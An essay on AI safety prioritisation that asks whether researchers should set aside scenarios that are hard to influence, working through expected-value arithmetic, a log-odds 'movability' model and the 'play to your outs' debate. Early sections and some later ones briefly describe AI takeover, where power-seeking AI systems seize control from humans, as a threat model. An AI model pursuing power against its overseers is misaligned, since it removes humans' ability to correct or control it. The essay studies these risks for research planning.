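# Should AI safety work ignore scenarios that are hard to influence?

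## What makes a scenario hard to influence?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. It has too few people and too little money to work on every bad future its researchers worry about, so they have to choose. Some people in the field argue that effort should go where it can change the outcome, with little or none going to scenarios (possible futures described specifically enough to plan for) that it probably cannot change. How good this rule is depends a great deal on what "cannot change" means, and people use the phrase for several quite different situations.

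Take a researcher who has one year to spend and three scenarios in view.

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that the danger arises because power is useful for almost any long-term goal.

In extreme power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) distinguishes this from AI takeover because humans end up holding the power.

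80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario, taken from a paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, in which people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any sudden seizure of power. The AI systems follow human directions, but competition drives companies and governments to hand over more and more control to them.

### Stakes, tractability and neglectedness

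The researcher wants to know the marginal value of the year in each case, meaning the expected good done by one more unit of work or money. Nobody can measure that directly, so a common approach splits it into three factors that are easier to estimate separately. According to the wiki entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 while choosing causes for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the fullest statement of that form.

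Stakes are the difference in value between a scenario going well and going badly. 80,000 Hours uses "scale" to mean how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. For a scenario that may not happen, the scale is the stakes multiplied by the probability that it happens. Scale is measured in good done per percentage point of the problem solved. "Good" can mean healthy years of life, extinction risk avoided or any other measure, as long as it stays the same across the comparison.

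Tractability is the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours calls it "solvability" and asks what fraction of the remaining problem would be solved if direct effort doubled.

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives. It is measured by the percentage increase in resources that one extra unit represents, so an additional person matters more in a small field. Hadshar knew of a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration, while 80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand work on major AI risks of all kinds.

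Multiplied together, the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit) = good done ÷ extra unit

An invented example shows how the factors trade off. Scenarios A and B each have a one in ten chance of happening, and 10,000 points of value depend on how each one goes. Completely solving either is therefore worth 1,000 points in expectation, or 10 points for every 1% solved. Fifty people work on A, where progress is slow and doubling resources would solve 1% of the problem. Two thousand people work on B, where doubling resources would solve 10%. These tractability values follow *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which suggests that doubling resources might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where it is slow.

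| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done per 1% of the problem solved | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Increase in resources from one more person-year | 2% | 0.05% |
| Good done per extra person-year | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |

Scenario A is ten times harder, and yet a year spent on it does four times as much good, because B already has forty times as many people. A loses its lead only if a doubling of effort there would solve less than 0.25% of the problem. (The table spreads the gain from a doubling evenly. Under logarithmic returns, where each doubling adds about the same progress, both bottom figures rise by a factor of about 1.4 and the ranking stays put.)

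### A rate, not a verdict

It is tempting to hear "intractable" as "impossible". The framework has no such category. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) described the tractability term as an elasticity, an economist's word for how strongly one quantity responds to a proportional change in another. In symbols, let V be the value of a full solution and S(r) the fraction of the problem solved when total resources are r. The value of a little extra work is then

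V × dS/dr = V × (r × dS/dr) × (1/r)

The last factor is neglectedness, and the middle one, in brackets, is tractability. Tractability measures how much more of the problem would be solved by adding a little effort to the present level. It can be substantial even if nobody will ever solve the problem completely. It can also be near zero for a problem that is certain to be solved, if the people already working on it will solve it just as soon without help.

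80,000 Hours also treats influence as a matter of degree in its scoring table. The top row is for problems that a doubling of effort would solve entirely, and the bottom row is for problems where a doubling would solve 0.01%, so the table has no row for problems that more effort wouldn't help at all.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt contrasted a perpetual motion machine, which is probably impossible, with sending people to other stars, which may be possible but not soon. Extra work today is close to worthless in both cases. He estimated a much higher value for work on nuclear fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a working technology, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached a hundred times its level to date. His formula multiplies the benefit by the chance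 of success, then divides by annual spending times the natural logarithm of 100. The result was an expected $22 of benefit for each extra dollar. He presented the inputs as rough, but the estimate suggested that extra spending can be well worth it even when a problem has an even chance of remaining unsolved after a hundredfold increase in total spending.

### Four meanings of "hard to influence"

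A low tractability score can reflect quite different obstacles. Two people may agree that a scenario is hard to influence but disagree about why, and the sensible response depends on the obstacle.

Some scenarios are hard to influence because nothing can change their probability. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, for example, though building codes greatly affect how many people die in one. Hadshar allows that power concentration might be similar, since the forces behind it, such as AI replacing human workers and feedback loops that give one developer a large lead, could be too strong to stop. Movability, the change in an outcome's probability from one more unit of effort, would then be close to zero. Hedging, which reduces the harm if the scenario occurs without making it less likely, would still be possible.

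A scenario can also be hard to influence because nothing can change how it turns out once it happens. 80,000 Hours describes the loss of control to vastly more capable AI systems as a one-way transition, after which humans have no further chance to shape the future. Unlike with an earthquake, preparing for the aftermath is useless, so all the value of the work lies in prevention. Takeover is still worth working on, and its finality is much of the reason to try to prevent it. The expected loss from any scenario is its probability multiplied by the damage it does, so a scenario is entirely beyond influence only if work can lower neither.

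In other scenarios, effort helps only at a very large scale. 80,000 Hours reports that some people think it virtually impossible to reduce the risk from power-seeking AI without stopping all AI development. If they are right, one researcher's year of work achieves almost nothing by itself, while an agreement among the leading AI powers might achieve a great deal. The three-factor arithmetic is a poor fit for this pattern. It suits problems with diminishing returns, as the *ITN framework* entry notes. In 2022, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder proposed a variant that also covers constant and increasing returns.

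Cotton-Barratt distinguishes a problem's absolute priority, which is how much the world as a whole should spend on it, from its marginal priority, which is how much good the next unit of spending would do. A halt to AI development could have high absolute priority but low marginal priority, which would make it a job for governments and a poor use of one person's year. The low marginal priority still needs an argument, because a small chance of solving a whole problem can be worth as much as steady progress on part of it. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it, and the same logic applies to tiny chances. In the example above, a year of work with one chance in 10,000 of bringing about an agreement that solved the entire problem would be worth 0.1 points, twice the value of a year on Scenario B. However, people may not be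 able to estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten.

Finally, a scenario may be hard to influence because nobody can tell whether an action would help or harm. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. Publicity carries a similar risk, because a detailed account of how a small group could take control might also give such groups ideas. This is part of why Hadshar thinks most people should, for now, keep power concentration in mind without working on it directly.

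An expected value of zero is especially misleading when it comes from uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm. Suppose a policy is equally likely to do 50 points of good or 50 points of harm. Its expected value is zero, the same as that of a policy with no effect. But this policy would change the outcome, so a reliable finding about whether it helps or harms would be more useful than any study of a policy that truly had no effect.

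### Unlikely, unimportant, or hard to influence

People often call a scenario hard to influence when they mean one of two other things. One is that the scenario does not matter much. Cotton-Barratt would not spend an hour helping a bee because so little is at stake, even though it would be easy and nobody else is doing it. He would not work on perpetual motion either, but for an unrelated reason, which is that effort is futile even though success would be fantastic.

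80,000 Hours weighs a problem's difficulty alongside its size and how neglected it is. It says that ageing plays some part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and that only a tiny number of research institutes work on preventing its causes. Many scientists believe the problem is very hard, and 80,000 Hours treats this as a major reason against working on it now, but accepts that the problem's size and neglect could be enough to outweigh the difficulty.

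The other judgment is that the scenario will probably not happen. Estimates of a scenario's probability can differ more than a millionfold. When the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers of his 2021 report how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070, their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, according to 80,000 Hours. But these estimates don't measure how much a year of work would change the probability. A scenario at 77% might be close to inevitable, or it might be that likely only because so few people have tried to prevent it. One at 1% might stay at 1% whatever anyone does, or a simple precaution might remove most of the risk.

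Low probability reduces the value of working on a scenario because it reduces what a full solution is worth. In the worked example, cutting the chance of Scenario A from one in ten to one in twenty cuts the value of a year's work on it from 0.2 points to 0.1, which is still double the value of a year on B. Someone who marks A down for being improbable, then marks it down again as "hard to influence" on the same evidence, has counted the low probability twice. 80,000 Hours gives double counting as one reason for replacing informal impressions of the three factors with defined quantities.

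80,000 Hours considers tractability typically harder to score than scale or neglectedness. Estimates of scale and neglectedness can at least start from things that exist today, such as budgets and headcounts, but estimating tractability requires forecasting what future work would achieve. For AI-driven power concentration, there is hardly any record to base that forecast on. Hadshar writes that so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows what works.

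## What is the case for setting such scenarios aside?

People who would set hard-to-influence scenarios aside usually start by sorting possible futures by how much they depend on extra safety work. In an easy world, things go well even without extra work. In a hopeless world, things go badly however much anyone does. In an undecided world, extra work could change the outcome. A year of extra research might produce the same papers in all three worlds, but it can affect the outcome only in the undecided one. So even a researcher who has no idea which world is real seems to have a reason to choose work that would help in the undecided one.

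### Sorting worlds by difficulty

Most people who use this split are thinking about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which sets out the AI company Anthropic's research strategy, uses a version of the split. In optimistic scenarios, the techniques of 2023 are already largely enough. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can solve the problem. Anthropic expected safety research to have an "outsized impact" in the intermediate scenarios and to make little difference to the risk in the pessimistic ones.

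The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for passing over easy worlds in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that cycle works for AI, in his view, humanity probably survives anyway, so people trying to reduce extinction risk should generally focus on worlds where the cycle fails.

Some people doubt that scenarios where alignment is technically easy will turn out well without extra effort. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a chart comparing possible levels of alignment difficulty to famous challenges, from building a steam engine up to the Apollo programme and beyond. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), his colleague Evan Hubinger expects developers to succeed at the steam-engine level, where they only have to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect. A reply, *If AI alignment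 is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that people would probably still die in that scenario unless governments and AI developers started taking extinction risk more seriously. A problem can be technically easy and still go unsolved, so if the reply is right, the outcome of some scenarios that look easy is undecided and safety work could change it.

The argument for setting hopeless scenarios aside appears in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. An investor asks a security expert to advise a company that is building trading drones and has no interest in security. The investor hopes that some advice might raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert answers that effort multiplies the odds and doesn't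 add percentage points. If the odds against success start at 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but this raises the probability of success by only four in a million. For a project that started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise the chance to 47%. The expert therefore recommends triage, giving up on projects that nobody can save.

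### The argument in premises

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. Safety work has limited people and money, so effort spent on one scenario is not available for another.
2. The value of effort in a scenario is the change it makes to the outcome, multiplied by what is at stake. How bad or how likely a disaster is gives no reason to work on it if the work changes nothing.
3. The same effort changes the probability of a good outcome much less when that outcome is nearly certain or nearly impossible than when it could go either way.
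4. Researchers can identify, at least roughly, some scenarios in which the outcome is nearly certain one way or the other.
5. Those scenarios are not so much more probable, more important or more neglected than the undecided ones that this makes up for the difference.

Conclusion: some of the effort that would go to the nearly settled scenarios would do more good in the undecided ones.

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe to accept. Premise 3 is a general claim about how effort affects probabilities, and the drone example is an argument for it. Whether premises 4 and 5 are true depends on the scenario, so the argument can succeed for some scenarios and fail for others.

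Premise 4 is easier to meet for some comparisons than for others. AI takeover and gradual disempowerment have different descriptions, so a researcher can choose to work on one and not the other. But an easy and a hopeless version of takeover could look identical in advance. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that there was still little evidence to rule out Apollo-level difficulty. His colleague Jan Leike gave a reason in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't yet really superhuman.

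Research can also change which scenarios are hopeless. *Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty* describes alignment research as a process of dealing with progressively harder scenarios, raising the chance of a good outcome as it proceeds. If so, a scenario that is hopeless with this year's techniques may be undecided with next year's. The argument for setting hopeless scenarios aside therefore applies only to those that would stay hopeless whatever anyone did, which are much harder to identify.

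### Working on the less likely scenario

The argument can favour a scenario that will probably never happen. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered this possibility in 2020 while answering questions online about the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel said that the more gradual AI progress is, the more he worries about political instability and "bad attractor states" relative to alignment failures. An attractor state is a condition that a society tends to drift into and has trouble leaving. But he thought alignment was probably more tractable, because some amount of technical research, though perhaps a very large amount, would probably solve it. Avoiding a bad attractor state might require international institutions far stronger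 than any in history, and structural barriers might make it impossible no matter how much research is done. He therefore found it at least plausible that safety and governance researchers should focus on "brain-in-a-box" scenarios, in which one very capable AI system appears suddenly, even if those scenarios are relatively unlikely.

Work on a less likely scenario can do more good if that scenario is easier to influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden scenario has a 10% chance of being the real one and a gradual scenario has a 50% chance. If the scenario it targets is real, a year of work raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points for the sudden scenario and 0.01 points for the gradual one. The leverage of the work is this gain multiplied by the stakes, or its expected impact given that a particular scenario is the real one. With equal stakes, a year spent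 on the sudden scenario does twice as much expected good as a year spent on the gradual one, although the gradual one is five times as likely.

Garfinkel reported "some not-fully-worked-out discomfort" with this possibility. He noted that some of the work would be useful in several scenarios anyway, and that working on present-day problems builds skills and reputation. He was comfortable recommending more effort to assess how tractable the different problems are and how likely the less familiar risks are.

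That caution is reasonable. Even if some amount of research would solve alignment, one more year of it might not help much, because the amount needed might be enormous. And legislation or political organising might overcome a barrier that research can't. Garfinkel compares what research could achieve on each problem, so the comparison bears more directly on how a researcher should spend a year than on how much attention the whole field should give to structural risks.

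### Affectable worlds

*Different senses of alignment by default* uses the term "affectable worlds" for scenarios in which human choices make the most difference to the outcome. It divides opinion about alignment into five positions.

| Position | What it would take to avoid catastrophic misalignment |
|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Nothing special, because advanced intelligence leads to good behaviour |
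| Semi-weak alignment by default | Ordinary market incentives |
| Weak alignment by default | Market incentives, plus normal levels of concern and the usual policy responses |
| Tractable alignment | Targeted research, new but realistic policies and unusual concern for safety at AI companies |
| Intractable alignment | Drastic limits on AI development, probably through international agreement |

According to the post, special effort can make the most difference in the fourth world, where it is both necessary and likely to succeed. In the first three, extra effort is unnecessary or brings diminishing returns. In the fifth, the only option left is to restrict AI development itself, which would be immensely difficult to coordinate and enforce.

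The post then multiplies a world's probability by the value of an intervention in that world and by the intervention's tractability. Its author puts the probability of the tractable world a bit below 50% but argues that this world can still dominate the calculation, since work there is less likely to be wasted. "Value" here has to mean the value of a success, because the expected benefit of trying already accounts for tractability, and multiplying by it again would count the difficulty twice.

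A plan made for one world can also do damage in another. The post warns that policies designed for intractable alignment, such as aggressive restrictions on AI, could be counterproductive if alignment is tractable. In the first world, safety work might do net harm by diverting resources from real problems and delaying technology that would reduce other risks. So planning for the undecided world can harm the others, because extra work that may not make them any safer from misalignment can still make them poorer or slower to deal with other problems.

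The author concludes that discussion and resources should centre on worlds where people have the most influence, but that this "doesn't mean ignoring tail scenarios".

### The hidden-difficulty model

Premise 3 can be made precise. Forethought, a research group that studies how to handle the arrival of advanced AI, develops an idea of Cotton-Barratt's in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), using a formal model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato.

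The paper begins with a campaigner who thinks a bill has a 50% chance of passing a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and will listen to their constituents, so lobbying them could well change the result. In the other, most members will follow the mayor, whose mind is probably made up, and the campaigner's estimate is 50% only because outsiders don't know which way the mayor leans. The probability is the same in both versions, but lobbying the members is much less likely to matter in the second.

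Let p be the "objective" chance of a good outcome, which is roughly how often it would happen if history ran many times from almost the same starting point. The odds are p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that one unit of effort always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, α, whatever the starting probability. If B is the baseline and E is the amount of extra effort, then

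ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = B + αE

Solving for p gives

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(B + αE))

Plotted against effort, this is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is the movability:

dp/dE = αp(1 − p)

| Chance of a good outcome (p) | Movability | Approximate gain from one unit if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25α | 2.5 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.09α | 0.9 points |
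| 1% | 0.0099α | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 0.001α | 0.01 points |

Effort therefore changes the probability of an outcome about 25 times as much when that outcome has a 50% chance as when it has a 1% chance. The formula is symmetrical, so an outcome with a 99% chance is as hard to move as one with a 1% chance, and both easy and hopeless worlds get low priority.

### What uncertainty does to movability

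Usually nobody knows p, so expected movability has to be an average over the values p might have. With α fixed, that average depends on the mean of p minus the mean of p². The mean of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, which measures how widely the possible values spread around their mean. Writing p̄ for the mean of p,

expected movability = α × [p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p]

For a given mean, uncertainty about p always lowers expected movability by α times the variance. If a scenario has either a 1% or a 99% chance of going well, with the two equally likely, the mean is 0.5, as for a toss-up. But the variance is 0.49², or 0.2401, so expected movability is 0.25α − 0.2401α = 0.0099α. Averaging the two cases directly gives the same result, because movability is 0.0099α in each. A scenario known to be a toss-up has a movability of 0.25α, so two people who both report even odds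 can face a 25-fold difference in how much their work would be expected to change the outcome.

Forethought applied the model to flourishing, which it defines as reaching a mostly great future, given that humanity survives. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Is flourishing predetermined?*, considers someone who puts the chance of flourishing at 10%. If that is the true chance, movability is 0.09α. But the person might reach 10% by being about 90% sure that flourishing is practically impossible and fairly sure that it is guaranteed otherwise, in which case movability is close to zero.

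The paper's best guess lies between these. It puts most of the probability on a true chance of flourishing close to zero, about 10% on a chance between 0.1 and 0.95, and a little on a chance near 1. This uncertainty makes the expected movability of work on flourishing about 60% lower than it would be if we were sure of a single value. Forethought calls the result a "real but modest" reason to value such work less.

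The 60% depends on one author's guesses, but ordinary assumptions also give a penalty of roughly that size. For someone with no information, the paper starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard U-shaped distribution that puts extra weight near 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.5 and its variance is 0.125, so the penalty is exactly half.

A much larger penalty requires a lot of confidence that the outcome is settled. Suppose someone is 80% sure that an outcome is completely settled, with success and failure equally likely, and assigns the other 20% to a true toss-up. Expected movability is 0.2 × 0.25α, or 0.05α, a fifth of the value for a known toss-up. For the penalty to be a hundredfold, this person would have to be 99% sure that the outcome was settled. The paper remarks on how small the penalties are even for distributions that look almost entirely predetermined, and regards a factor of two as "small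 change" given the other uncertainties.

Comparing work on flourishing with work on survival, which means avoiding extinction and disasters about as bad, gave a similar result. The author thought people know more about the chance of survival than about the chance of flourishing. Nuclear near-misses suggest that survival was never guaranteed, and it is easy to imagine humanity lasting at its present level of technology. The penalty for work on survival is therefore smaller, and that work looked about twice as good relative to work on flourishing as it had before.

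The same paper offers another reason to give some scenarios less weight. If the value of the future is roughly the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then flourishing, raising one is worth more when the other is high. Suppose one project adds two percentage points to the chance of survival in a world where flourishing has a 5% chance, and another adds one point in an equally likely world where flourishing has a 50% chance. The second project is worth five times as much. Forethought's rule of thumb is to act as if one were optimistic about the factors one isn't working on.

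### Where the model breaks down

The most serious limitation is that α, the amount a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success, can differ greatly from one problem to another. A problem with a 50% chance of success has a 25-fold advantage over one with a 1% chance only if α is the same for both. If α is 25 times as large for the second problem, the advantage disappears. A low probability of success is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard to influence, unless someone has also estimated α. Forethought doesn't present the model as a general method for ranking problems. It considers the model reasonably suited to flourishing, because α stays the same in a before-and-after comparison of one problem, and because one can assume similar values of α for flourishing and survival.

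The variance formula also does not hold in general if α depends on p, and the error can go either way. In the earlier scenario, p had an even chance of being 0.01 or 0.99. If p were 0.01 only because almost nobody had tried to help, early effort might be 20 times as powerful there as in the 99% case. Expected movability would then be about 0.1α instead of 0.0099α, where α is the value in the 99% case. But if p were 0.01 because strong economic forces were pushing the other way and absorbed whatever effort anyone made, α would be lower where p was low, and the true penalty would be larger than the formula gives.

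The model also deals with small additions of effort. Large campaigns can behave differently, because at the bottom of the curve each unit of effort makes the next one more productive. Raising an outcome from 1% to 50% takes as much effort as raising it from 50% to 99%, and both gain 49 percentage points. One researcher with a spare year should therefore prefer to work on the outcome at 50%, but a government able to supply the whole campaign would have no such reason to prefer it, provided that α stayed constant throughout.

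Movability also differs from tractability, and confusing the two can make a scenario look worse than it is. Forethought compares raising a probability from 98% to 99% with raising one from 80% to 90%. Each change closes half the remaining gap, so if both take the same percentage increase in effort, they are equally tractable, but the second raises the probability by ten times as much. Movability already accounts for how neglected a problem is and how much of it remains, so it should be multiplied only by the full value of the outcome.

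Finally, the model treats the outcome as a single event that either happens or doesn't. A commenter on the forum summary objected that the possibilities are "lumpier", ranging from stagnation on Earth to the settlement of many galaxies, with many stages in between. If so, effort could still affect which of the lesser outcomes occurs even if the best one is out of reach. The model also omits hedging, because hedging doesn't change the probability of the event.

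### How much less weight?

Within these limits, the argument supports giving less weight, but not zero weight, to scenarios that are close to settled, other things being equal. Movability is zero only if p is exactly 0 or 1, or if effort has no effect on the odds. Anthropic also gave pessimistic scenarios some weight in 2023. Its plan for them was to gather evidence that safety techniques were failing and raise the alarm, and it said it should act as though such a scenario might be real until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

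If the odds really are a million to one against, movability is practically zero. But "hopeless" can also describe a 1% chance, where movability is about 10,000 times higher, and few people can tell such small probabilities apart. Even modest doubt about the odds can greatly raise the movability one should expect. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is one in ten, should expect a movability of about 0.009α, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower estimate is wrong.

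The other things are often unequal as well. In the invented comparison, 50 people worked on Scenario A and 2,000 on Scenario B. Suppose that A now has a 1% chance of going well and B has a 50% chance, and that one more person shifts a scenario's log-odds in inverse proportion to the number already working on it. A's α is then 40 times B's, and an extra person does about 1.6 times as much good on A. With equal stakes, B becomes the better choice only if A's chance of going well is below about 0.6%.

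## Should they get less work, or none?

If hard-to-influence scenarios deserve less attention, planners still have to decide how much less. They could weight by influence, multiplying each scenario's probability by the difference that work could make in it, so that a hard scenario usually keeps a small share of the effort. Or they could condition on influence, which means planning as if only the scenarios where work could matter were possible and giving the hard ones no effort.

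### Where the two methods part ways

Let p be the probability of a scenario and d the good a project would do in that scenario. Weighting means scoring the project by the sum of p × d over every scenario. Conditioning means summing p × d over only the scenarios where work could matter, then dividing by their combined probability.

Conditioning is a harmless shortcut if no available project makes any difference in the other scenarios. The conditioned score is then the weighted score divided by a constant, so both methods rank projects in the same order. But suppose a policy would do 10 points of good in an undecided world, which has a 20% chance of being real, and 3 points of harm otherwise. Its conditioned score is 10, but its weighted score is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4. Aggressive restrictions on AI could do this kind of harm if alignment proved tractable.

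Conditioning can also mislead when the policy does no harm in the other scenarios. A 20% chance of gaining 10 points is worth 2 points in expectation, so the policy isn't worth doing if it means giving up 3. Someone who ignores the other 80% sees a gain of 10 and gives up the 3. A card player faces the same choice when deciding whether to resign. If winning is worth $100 to her and an early night is worth $1, she should resign once her chance of winning falls below 1%, but she never will if she considers only the outcomes in which she wins.

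### An example about regulation

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates weighting with a variable called "appetite for AI regulation", which runs from 0 to 10. Low values are more likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to nothing at 10. Influence is greatest in the middle. If appetite is very low, any regulation that passes will be too weak, and if it is very high, adequate regulation will pass without extra help. The post models influence as the slope of an S-shaped logistic curve "with a scale of 1.5", which I take here to be centred on 5, the middle of the range. The weighted impact at a value x is then proportional to

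(10 − x) × (slope of the logistic curve at x)

The post puts the peak of this product at about 4.6 and two thirds of the available impact between 4 and 6, a range with only a 20% chance of containing the true value. The 20% is correct, but the peak and the two-thirds share are inconsistent with each other. The scale usually divides the distance from the centre, so a larger scale makes a flatter curve. If 1.5 is instead the steepness, which multiplies the distance, the curve is much narrower.

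| | Peak of weighted impact | Share of impact between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures in the post | 4.6 | about 67% |
| Recomputed with a steepness of 1.5 | 4.8 | 64% |
| Recomputed with a scale of 1.5 | 4.2 | 35% |

A peak of 4.6 would need a scale of about 1.03, and then only 46% of the impact would lie between 4 and 6.

The general point still holds after the correction. Work has the same influence at 2 as at 8, but 2 is four times as likely, so it should get four times the weight. With a steepness of 1.5, about 24% of the impact lies below 4 and only 12% above 6. Someone who considered only influence would treat the two sides as equally important.

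The correction matters more for anyone tempted to plan only for some scenarios. Planning only for values between 4 and 6 would ignore 36% of the available impact on the steep curve and 65% on the flat one. Nobody has measured the shape of this curve, so we don't know whether the neglected part is the smaller or larger share of the impact.

### Playing to your outs

Some well-known advice from card games seems to recommend conditioning. *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015), an article from Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of *Magic: The Gathering*, defines an "out" as a card or situation that a player needs to win. A player who is losing should identify her outs and play as though one of them will come up. The article describes a player named Craig who aimed a damage spell at his opponent when his odds were slim, then drew the card that dealt the last three points of damage.

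Jeffrey Ladish applied the advice to AI risk in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He was answering a post Yudkowsky published on April Fools' Day, which Ladish took to be mostly serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed because alignment was so hard, and he suggested that people aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival adds one bit of dignity, even if the chance still rounds to 0%.

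Measuring success in log-odds removes much of the reason to prefer undecided worlds, because in the hidden-difficulty model a unit of effort shifts the log-odds equally in every world. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that maximising average log-odds can also mean choosing a lower chance of survival. An even gamble between a 0.1% and a 1% chance gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a known 0.5% chance. But the gamble's average log-odds equal those of a known chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the 0.5%. They might even avoid learning whether their true chance was 0.1% or 1%.

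Yudkowsky replied that log-odds were a short-term guide and that absolute probability was what counted in the long run. He compared this to a gambler who stakes only a fraction of her money because she expects more chances to bet. This makes log-odds a reasonable way to track progress when many people must each contribute a little, but not a measure of how much good each contribution does.

Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. He found talk of dying demotivating. He also denied that he was telling people to bet on one unlikely scheme. If someone had no good outs, playing to their outs might mean spending most of their time looking for some, such as new alignment strategies, talented researchers or policies that would give people more time.

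Many of the commenters were unconvinced. Joe Collman objected that people working on AI, unlike a *Magic* player, don't know their outs. A plan that looks like an out may not be one, and the outs they can think of may be a small fraction of those that exist. By playing to those, they may ruin others without noticing. Another commenter added that one of the outs might be that the next few turns go less badly than expected. In that case, nearly any gamble on a particular card does worse than ordinary sensible play.

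The most damaging objection applies even to a careful planner. A card player can calculate what she gives up by playing for one card because she knows what is in the deck, but in AI safety it is unclear which scenarios are possible. Ladish accepted that finding outs, or remaining ways to win, was very hard, but he worried more about people failing to look for good plans than about people adopting dangerous ones. Collman answered that it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people drawn to bad plans could outweigh many drawn to good ones.

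In the same comment thread, another reader pointed out that the slogan doesn't account for the pain an attempt would cause. A drastic action that improves the chance of survival by 2 percentage points might justify a lot of pain, while one that improves it by 0.02 points might not. A player who cares only about winning would take the action in both cases if it was her best out.

The slogan "play to your outs" can even lead people to opposite kinds of work. Wentworth passes over easy worlds because he expects humanity to survive them anyway. Others have taken the slogan to mean acting as though alignment is easy, because they think humanity is doomed if it is hard. One alignment researcher rejected this second use after multiplying the probability of each case by the value of work in that case, and judged the result for the hard case large enough to keep working on it. This method weights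 the two cases, and it can favor either one depending on the numbers.

*Success without dignity* disputes the premise that humanity is stuck at the bottom of the success curve, and argues that every improvement raises the odds of success. If this is right, people have much less reason to pretend they are in a better world, because they can do useful work in the one they think they are in.

### How assumptions compound

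Yudkowsky had made his main argument against conditioning five years earlier, in the drone dialogue he wrote at MIRI. After hearing the security expert's bad news, the investor wonders whether to assume that everything the expert says is false. She reasons that she will probably lose anyway if it is true, so she can win only in worlds where it is false. She admits that she says this whenever victory starts to look unlikely. The expert replies that someone might make one such unlikely assumption in a lifetime, but that doing it more than once is "sheer madness".

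The arithmetic supports the expert. Suppose a planner makes five convenient, independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true. None looks reckless on its own, but the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A project that helps only if all five are true has to do 32 times as much good in that case to match a rival project that helps equally in every case.

Milder assumptions compound too. If five independent assumptions are each 80% likely, there is a 33% chance that all of them hold. With ten, the chance is 11%. The probability falls less if the assumptions tend to be true together. For example, if five 50% assumptions are always either all true or all false, the chance that all of them hold is still 50%.

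A weighted calculation includes these losses automatically, because it assigns each assumption a probability. Someone who conditions on the assumptions has to remember every loss, and in his 2022 post Yudkowsky doubted that people even count them. He also argued that surviving worlds would mostly be ones where something unexpected went right and people were in a position to use it. Someone who had already bet on one piece of luck would be badly placed to benefit from a different one.

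Ladish replied that any workable plan probably needs several things to go right. He thought it legitimate to choose one of them and start work, even if the others will probably not happen in time. For instance, someone developing a way to detect deception in AI systems is relying on companies to use it.

The reply is correct and compatible with weighting. Suppose a plan needs three independent parts to succeed, and each has a 50% chance. The whole plan then has a 12.5% chance. A researcher who raises one part's chance to 60% raises the plan's chance to 15%. She can do her daily work as though the other parts will succeed, since her part is useless otherwise. But when she compares this project with another, she should count a gain of 2.5 percentage points, not 10.

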